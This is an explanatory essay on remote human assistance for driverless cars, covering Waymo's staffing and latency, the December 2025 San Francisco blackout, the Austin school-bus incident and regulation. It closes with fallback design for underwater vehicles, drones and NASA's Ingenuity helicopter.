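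When a remote agent advises a vehicle, the agent's thinking time adds far more delay than the network. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to look at the scene. If an agent takes five seconds, an answer from Arizona, with a network delay of 150 milliseconds each way, arrives after 5.3 seconds. An answer from the Philippines, with 250 milliseconds each way, arrives after 5.5 seconds, which is about 4% longer.

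Markey's office takes the difference more seriously, because Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one. It argues that every millisecond counts when a vehicle in danger needs guidance. That would be true if the vehicle needed a remote person's answer to avoid a crash, but Waymo and Zoox both say their cars don't.

If that reply is correct, delay should mostly affect how long a car holds up traffic. If it is wrong, a faster network would not help much, because a person who needs five seconds to answer is too slow to prevent a collision, even from nearby. A pedestrian walks about 7 m in that time. Either way, safety depends mainly on whether the car can handle immediate hazards alone, and the delay figures provide little evidence about that.

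Waymo tells its agents to escalate the problem if a delay becomes significant, and it designs its cars to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. Waymo calls its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, and the real ratio probably differs from this estimate because some of the fleet is always charging, parked or under repair.

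About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A senior team based entirely in the US handles collisions and deals with the police. The overseas agents need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one, and Waymo trains them in the road rules where its cars operate. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American driving test. The other companies employ only people in the US, almost all of whom hold US licences.

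The staffing figures give only a rough ceiling on how often the cars ask for help. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took an agent 30 seconds and all 70 agents worked without a break, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. If they were busy only a tenth of the time, the rate would be one for every 28 miles. Both rates are consistent with what Waymo disclosed, and neither includes requests that the cars resolve before an agent answers.

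Staff also need spare capacity to handle sudden peaks in requests. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are, and can bring in more people, transfer requests to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. The job probably includes long quiet periods, but an assistant still has to be alert enough to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds of a request.

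### The dispute over how often the cars ask

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles request help, and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does. All seven declined to give a rate. Markey's office concluded that the companies were hiding "their AVs' true level of autonomy". It argues that vehicles that people constantly help still depend heavily on humans, even if nobody steers them remotely.

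The companies gave several reasons for refusing to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because its cars resolve most of them on their own. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter, and cited trade secrets for the parts it left out.

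The argument about comparisons is reasonable. Suppose two identical fleets each encounter 1,000 situations in which a vehicle is uncertain how to proceed. One fleet requests help immediately each time and then withdraws 900 of the requests, while the other waits a few seconds and sends only the 100 requests that are still needed. The first fleet's request rate is ten times higher, although people help both fleets equally often. Agreeing on a definition of a request, or publishing withdrawn and answered requests separately, would address this problem, so it doesn't justify publishing nothing. Confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold the figures from a regulator that can keep them secret than from the public.

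Even a standard rate would be hard to interpret, because a vehicle may ask rarely either because it is competent or because it is overconfident. These invented figures are for three fleets that each drive 10,000 miles:

| Fleet | Situations where the car's own choice would be wrong | Requests | Wrong choices it asked about | Wrong choices it made without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 20 | 40 | 19 | 1 |
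| Overconfident | 100 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Cautious | 100 | 400 | 95 | 5 |

The competent and overconfident fleets ask for help at the same rate, but the overconfident one makes 90 times as many mistakes without asking. The cautious fleet asks at ten times that rate, so it looks the least autonomous, but it is far safer than the overconfident fleet.

Markey's second question, about how often an answer changes the plan, would help a little. If people always answer correctly, the answer changes the plan in 48% of the competent fleet's requests, 25% of the overconfident fleet's and 24% of the cautious fleet's. So the two figures together would distinguish the competent fleet from the overconfident one. They would also show that the cautious fleet asks more often, but not whether this is because it faces difficult situations more often or because it recognises more of those it faces.

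The figure in the last column is the most informative, but a company can't get it from request logs, which omit cases where a car should have asked for help and didn't. The company would have to look for those cases in crashes, near misses and traffic violations, or replay ordinary journeys and check the car's decisions. For Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026, it would help to know whether each car asked for assistance before it entered the closed lanes.

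A falling rate of requests is ambiguous for the same reason. Waymo says that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile. The rate would fall if the cars were getting better at driving, but also if Waymo had raised the level of doubt at which they ask for help. Any company has a financial reason to raise that level, because every request takes up staff time.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance for the drop. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether the cars need less help. Total interactions per mile would have fallen by 89% if other interactions had stayed at the same rate, but wouldn't have changed if other interactions had increased enough to offset the drop.

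### What the rules require

In a letter dated 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. His office had found no federal standards for it. He accepted that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

California adopted its own detailed rules on 28 April, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect immediately and others later. The main text is California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements for remote staff to vehicles in commercial service.

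The rules set separate requirements for remote driving and remote assistance. Remote drivers need a DMV permit, at least three years with a valid licence, and a record with no recent drink-driving conviction or at-fault injury crash. Remote assistants need a valid driving licence and training for each type of request they answer. The section on assistants doesn't specify an American licence, so it doesn't settle Markey's complaint about Waymo's overseas staff.

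California also requires assistants to be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. This goes further than advice and is useful when the assistant notices a danger that the car has missed, but it can leave the car standing in a traffic lane, which may also be dangerous.

To get a driverless permit, a company has to describe what triggers a request, how quickly staff respond, and what data they see. It must also report the average and maximum delay and explain how it tested that its operations can handle those delays. Aurora and Tesla gave Markey's office neither figure, but they would have to give both to the DMV. The public may not see them, because companies can ask the DMV to keep confidential business information out of the published version.

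The monthly reports for test vehicles cover system failures, hard braking, miles driven and immobilisations, in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it. For each immobilisation, the company must state whether remote assistance tried to move the vehicle. The reports don't include the number of requests for help, so a request doesn't appear in them if the car then drives on.

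The federal government has moved more slowly. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on new guidance for automated vehicles, its first update since 2017, and included remote assistance among the topics. NHTSA is also paying for a three-year, $5 million project to develop a national performance standard. NHTSA's partner is the SAE consortium organisation that runs the AVSC. Most of these companies' descriptions of remote assistance resemble the AVSC's definition.

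Zoox is under closer federal control than the others because its taxis don't meet some ordinary vehicle standards. Its exemption for demonstrations expressly allowed remote guidance and required training and reporting. In July, NHTSA granted it a commercial exemption for up to 2,500 robotaxis a year. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that NHTSA can update the conditions as the technology develops. The US transport secretary has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, which might weaken rules like California's.

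Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a driverless vehicle to be able to recognise the limits of its own system and put itself into a minimal risk condition when it reaches one. A human technical supervisor can approve manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle, but the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people.

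## What happens when the helper is slow, wrong or out of reach?

A vehicle that asks for help has to do something until the answer arrives, then decide what to do with the answer. Waymo's cars had trouble with both in the winter of 2025–26. Other vehicles work where no answer can reach them in time, so their designers have to choose a fallback in advance.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some junctions, the car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it should go and waited for the reply.

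Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and cars waiting for them added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

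The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, or almost two per car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so we can't tell from them how often a car failed to handle a dark traffic signal.

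Waymo hasn't explained what made the cars uncertain about dark signals, but one plausible reason is that dark signals are normally rare. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and the software mistakes a working signal for a dark one equally often, perhaps because of glare. Half the signals that look dark are then working, so it is sensible to ask a person. If a power cut darkens 90% of the signals in an area, only about one in 9,000 that look dark is working. Asking is then almost always unnecessary, but the car will keep doing it unless its software accounts for the power cut.

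### Why one shared cause overloads the staff

A company can keep its remote staff small because its cars usually need help at different times. Suppose 600 cars each ask for help once an hour, for unrelated reasons, making an average of ten requests a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, ten assistants can answer 20 a minute. If the requests arrive at random, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in ten hours, and the assistants will soon catch up.

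Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask four times an hour. The cars send 40 requests a minute, the assistants still answer 20, and a queue forms. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when enough cars are stuck. If N is the number of cars waiting, that happens when

40 × (600 − N)/600 = 20

which gives N = 300. Half the fleet is now standing at junctions, and each car waits 300/20 = 15 minutes. The queue builds quickly too, with nearly 150 cars in it after ten minutes.

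A larger fleet doesn't solve this problem, and may make it harder to notice. The number of unrelated requests in a minute typically varies by about the square root of its average, so 600 cars might make 10 requests, give or take 3, and 6,000 cars might make 100, give or take 10. The larger company can therefore answer promptly on ordinary days with proportionally less spare capacity, but a power cut that affects all its cars still multiplies the requests by four. Sharing assistants between cities helps if only one city is affected. Waymo had just over 2,500 cars in December 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so about a third of the fleet passed through the blackout area.

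The expected-cost rule fails here if each car assumes that help will arrive at its usual speed. Suppose an answer at a dark signal would cut the chance of a mistake from 3% to 1%, and the mistake would cost 500, so the answer is worth 10. If blocking a junction costs 2 a minute, a 15-second wait costs only 0.5 and the car should ask. A 15-minute wait costs 30, so the car would do better to proceed cautiously or stop where it blocks less traffic. It can make that choice only if the assistance system sends it the length of the queue.

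The order in which assistants answer the cars also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars. If five cars are in a line and an assistant answers the third, nothing moves. Smith suspected that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He was speculating about the cause, but the pictures showed cars blocking one another.

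The same event can also disconnect the cars from the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile-phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo attributes its delays to the number of requests, but a longer blackout or an earthquake could easily increase the need for help while preventing more cars from requesting it.

### What Waymo changed

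Hundreds of cars were effectively requesting help with the same problem, so Waymo introduced a way to handle it for all of them at once. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars there take this into account at dark signals. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that such cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

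This should work well for a power cut that somebody has identified, but it also removes a check that would sometimes have been useful. Police officers directed traffic at some of the dark junctions in December, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop will be wrong. Waymo's recall of November 2026 over manually directed traffic suggests that its cars couldn't always be relied on to detect when someone was directing traffic. A blackout notice should raise a car's estimate of the chance that the signal is dark, but not of the chance that nobody is directing traffic.

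The remedy also doesn't cover other events that affect many cars at once. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It isn't clear whether remote assistance was overloaded that day. A general message to the fleet is less useful in a flood, because the cars need to know which streets are flooded and how deeply.

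Koopman, the safety engineer, saw Waymo's trouble during the December blackout mainly as a failure of management. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, but that Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to struggle, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. He called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post that Smart Cities Dive quotes.

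The timing supports his point about suspending early. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows that the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. After a suspension, the cars still have to reach a depot or a parking space, and in a blackout they may have to cross more dark junctions to get there. A company that waits until the queue is long has to move its cars while the assistants are overloaded.

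### The work that fell to police and fire crews

On a day when San Francisco's emergency dispatchers took about 40% more calls than average, they also had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

The SFMTA filing, submitted also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes three cases in which Waymo cars hindered fire department crews. A car was blocking traffic at the substation fire when the first crew arrived at 2:20 pm, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other units. This was well before the surge in requests that Waymo describes, so the queue may not have contributed. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At about 5:40 pm, another car blocked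 a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher was still on hold to Waymo at 5:53 pm. The city had messaged the companies to keep their cars out of that area.

The city counts at least four incidents in which emergency workers had to move the cars, while Waymo knows of two. SFMTA says its records aren't designed for counting such incidents, and it believes they miss many because staff were dealing with the emergency instead of writing reports. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car got in the way of public transport, and one bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes.

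Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, testified that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that emergency services had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it tries to limit how often they need to, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. At the hearing, Sam Cooper of Waymo acknowledged that the company "did not perform well" on the day, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

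Emergency workers sometimes have to move stuck robotaxis even when there is no citywide emergency. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* found at least six cases in which they had to take control of a Waymo car and move it. In one, near Redwood City, the car got stuck among vehicles stopped after a fire disrupted traffic. Remote assistants couldn't get it moving, so Waymo called 911. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer moved the car, and the ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patients, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

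Austin police officers have also learned to knock on the window of an empty car so that it contacts Waymo's support staff, according to a Fast Company investigation summarised in GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*. In those cases, the officer has noticed that the car needs help before the car has detected it, or before anyone has responded to the car.

A company that counts only its assistants' wages and its passengers' delay will underestimate the harm of an extra ten minutes in the queue for help. The stopped car can also hold up the bus behind it, and a firefighter may have to move it. If the company doesn't bear the consequences for other people, it will tend to employ too few assistants for days when many cars need help at once.

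### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation, and the car did. It then asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

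These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Three passed it on the bus's side of the road after the Waymo car had stopped, and a fourth passed it just before the assistant answered. The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong.

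Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Waymo's overseas staffing is an unlikely explanation given the location. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to be the cause if the bus's signals were on throughout, because the bus would have looked much the same a second earlier. The assistant may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or made a mistake.

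The investigation, HWY26FH007, was still open in November 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB began investigating another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

Most of what we know about the wider problem concerns the cars' software. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they could pass a stopped school bus after first slowing or stopping for it, and said it had finished updating them on 17 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after that date. NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what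 caused the later incidents. We don't know how many of them involved a remote assistant. If an assistant's answer caused some of them, better detection of school buses would prevent those only if it led the car not to ask, or to reject the answer.

Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters every week more safely than human drivers do, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. It also says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If so, performance may have improved, but a citation requires somebody to report the car, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that the cars have stopped passing buses.

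### Why a vehicle can't easily reject bad advice

Zoox told Senator Edward J. Markey that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and the other six companies gave similar assurances, according to his office. In Austin, though, the assistant's answer was wrong and the car acted on it. As in the earlier cones example, the car had asked about something it couldn't check itself.

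The more a car needs advice, the less able it is to reject a wrong answer, and the reason is partly mathematical. Suppose again that assistants are right 95% of the time. If a car is 50% sure that the signals are active, the answer "No" lowers that to 5%. A car that accepts whichever answer is now more likely will overrule the assistant only if it was more than 95% sure before it asked, but a car that sure would have had little reason to ask.

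This assumes that the assistant is right equally often in easy and hard cases, which is probably too generous. If glare or a passing lorry has confused the software, it may also confuse a person looking at the same camera image. If assistants are right only 70% of the time in such cases, the answer "No" should lower a probability of 50% only to 30%. A car using the usual accuracy figure would lower it to 5%, which is much too low.

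The car should weigh the probability that the assistant is wrong against the harm a mistake would do. Suppose that passing an active school bus counts as 500 units of harm, and waiting for it to leave counts as 2. If an assistant answers "No" when asked whether the bus is active, and there is still a 5% chance that it is, driving on has an expected harm of 25, so the car should keep waiting. If a second assistant independently says "No", the probability falls to about 0.3% and the expected harm to 1.4, so the car can go. The car can act on a single "Yes", because waiting for a bus that isn't loading children does little harm.

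However, two assistants who see the same misleading picture aren't independent. A different view, perhaps after the lorry has passed, would be more useful. Waiting also works as a fixed rule. The car could stay put for a stationary school bus on the road until the bus moves off or a clear view shows that its lights are off and its stop arms are folded. As with Koopman's proposed rule for the Cruise taxi, the car would only need to recognise that it was in a dangerous kind of situation.

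A car can also be too ready to reject advice. Smith wondered whether some of the cars in San Francisco had refused everything their assistants suggested. Waymo attributed the problem to the backlog, so there is no evidence that this happened, but any check carries the risk. If a car rejects every path that crosses a solid line, no assistant can guide it around a fallen tree that blocks its lane. The check has to be strict about things the car can see well, such as a cyclist in its path, but slower to overrule a person whom the car has asked to interpret the scene.

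### When a car should stop waiting

Waymo designs its cars to pull over if they lose their connection, but in San Francisco many cars were still connected and waiting for an answer. A car also needs a limit on how long it waits. After perhaps 30 seconds without an answer, it could use the same fallback as if it had lost its connection.

The fallback may be impossible by then. A car at the front of a queue, asking for permission to cross a junction, often has nowhere to pull over until it has crossed. It could avoid this by asking earlier, while it can still park. This is like asking which of two streets it is on before their routes diverge, except that here asking early also leaves the car a safe place to stop.

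Cases like this are part of the dispute over what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that SAE's J3016 standard should set a minimum for it. J3016 distinguishes level 4 systems, which must handle their own failures within the conditions they are designed for, from level 3 systems, which may rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably closer to level 3. On that view, a car completes its fallback only when it has stopped somewhere acceptable.

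Whether a vehicle can acceptably stop and wait for help depends on its surroundings. A wheeled robot in an office corridor can stop almost anywhere, because it uses little power while stationary and people can walk around it. A Mars rover can usually wait for days. A car stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that is harmless in a side street may be a serious obstruction if an ambulance needs to pass. The number of stopped vehicles also matters, because six cars can close a junction where one would only be a nuisance.

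For vehicles that fly or dive, stopping may not be an option at all:

| Vehicle | Usual fallback | What the fallback needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Pull over | The position of the road edge and a free space | In a blocked lane or at a junction |
| Underwater vehicle | Float to the surface | Open water above | Under ice |
| Drone | Fly back to its starting point | Its current position | Where it has lost its satellite signal |
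| Mars helicopter | Land at once | Its speed over the ground | Over smooth sand |

### Under the ice

An underwater vehicle is out of reach most of the time. Radio signals, including those from satellites, travel only a short way through seawater, so the vehicle usually communicates by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 m per second, so a message takes ten seconds to cover 15 km. Acoustic links also carry far too little data for live video. The vehicle therefore navigates by dead reckoning, often measuring its speed with sound bounced off the seabed, and surfaces now and then for a satellite fix.

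In open water, an underwater vehicle has a simple and reliable fallback, which is to drop a weight and float to the surface. There it can find its position and call for help. This works even if the vehicle is completely lost, because buoyancy carries it up without navigation.

In Zilberstein's terms, floating up after an abort leads to a live state in open water but to a dead end under an ice shelf, because the vehicle ends up pressed against the underside of the ice, where it can't get a satellite fix and no ship can reach it. Autosub2, a British research submersible, disappeared under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica in February 2005. The inquiry couldn't establish the cause with certainty, but considered an abort and a loss of power among the most likely explanations.

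The better fallback under ice is to turn back, but the vehicle can do this only while it has enough energy. Suppose a submersible can travel 100 km on a full battery and plans to turn round 45 km under the ice. After 20 km, a damaged propeller doubles its energy use. The vehicle can still get out if it turns back by the 30 km point, where it has used 40 km worth of energy and needs the remaining 60 km worth for the 30 km return. If it continues to 45 km, it will have only enough energy to cover 15 km of the way back. So it has to detect the fault well before the fault stops it.

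Karl Reichard proposed a control architecture for this kind of problem in *Integrating Self-Health Awareness in Autonomous Systems* (2004). It passes information about the vehicle's health to the controller that chooses the vehicle's actions. In the example, the propeller fault would change the turning point. It could also change the fallback, because a controller with data showing that the vehicle is under ice can rule out floating up for any fault that leaves the vehicle able to turn back.

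Uncertainty about position matters little here if the vehicle has a wide exit. If drift is 0.5% of the distance travelled, a vehicle that goes 30 km in and 30 km out will be about 300 m from where it expects to be. That error hardly matters if the vehicle is heading for the open edge of an ice shelf, which is many kilometres wide, but the vehicle will be lost if it has to come up through a 100 m gap in the sea ice.

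### A drone that can't find its way home

Many drones have a return-to-home routine for when they lose radio contact with their operator. The drone uses satellite navigation to record its position when it takes off. If the link fails, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to the recorded position and lands.

Flying home works well when a drone loses its link to the operator, but not when it loses track of its position. The drone knows where home is, but it can't work out which way to fly without knowing where it is. A jammer may cause both failures at once by blocking the operator's radio and the satellite signals. A designer who treats the failures as independent will underestimate how often they happen together in places where there is jamming.

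A false satellite position is worse than none. If spoofed signals consistently place a drone 1 km east of its true position, it will calculate its course home from the wrong starting point, land 1 km west of home and report that it has arrived. The drone should therefore start its return-home routine only if its position estimate has passed checks against other sensors, such as the checks used to detect spoofing.

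Without a trustworthy position, a drone can try to hover, but it can't tell from its inertial sensors alone how fast the wind is carrying it. Flight software often falls back on a controlled descent instead. From 60 m up, a descent at 1 m per second takes a minute, and a wind of 5 m per second can carry the drone up to 300 m in that time. Descending at 3 m per second cuts the drift to 100 m but leaves less time to slow down before landing. Either descent may be acceptable over an empty field, but over a crowd or a motorway, landing immediately could be more dangerous than staying in the air a little longer.

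A downward-facing camera can help, because the drone can work out its speed from how the ground moves across the image. If the drone stored pictures on the way out, it may also be able to retrace its route by matching them in reverse order. Both methods need ground with recognisable details, so they work poorly over calm water or in the dark.

### Ingenuity over the sand

NASA's Ingenuity, a small helicopter that flew on Mars between 2021 and 2024, depended on a camera to navigate. Mars has no navigation satellites, and a radio signal from Earth takes about 3 to 22 minutes to get there. The longest of Ingenuity's 72 flights lasted less than three minutes, so every flight ended before anyone on Earth could respond to a problem.

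The vehicle's software picked out distinctive points on the ground, such as small rocks, and tracked how far they moved from one image to the next. It combined this movement with the height from a laser altimeter to calculate the vehicle's speed. Between images, it relied on inertial sensors.

On Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, one image went missing about 54 seconds after take-off, and every later image carried the wrong time. The helicopter was flying at 4 m per second and taking 30 pictures a second, so an error of one frame would have shifted its apparent position by about 13 cm. The software kept trying to correct for movement that hadn't happened, and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20° at times. It still landed within about 5 m of its target. NASA partly credited the designers' decision to have the software ignore the camera during the last phase of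 every landing. The helicopter therefore stopped using the faulty sensor without having to work out which sensor was at fault.

The same design helped less on Ingenuity's final flight, in January 2024, when the helicopter made a short vertical hop over smooth ripples of sand. NASA's investigation found that about 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter was probably moving sideways too fast when it touched down on a slope, and the sudden tilt overloaded and broke all four rotor blades.

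Software can easily detect a shortage of features, so the helicopter could have treated one as a sign that it was getting lost. But it had no good response, because it couldn't ask anyone for help and had no second sensor that measured its speed over the ground. Even an emergency landing depended on the failing estimate. If its computed orientation was off by 1°, Martian gravity would have added a false acceleration of about 0.065 m per second squared, and after 12 seconds the estimate of its sideways speed would have been off by almost 0.8 m per second. The safest time to act on the lack of features was before take-off, when Ingenuity was standing still on the sand and people on Earth had as long as they needed to decide whether it should fly.
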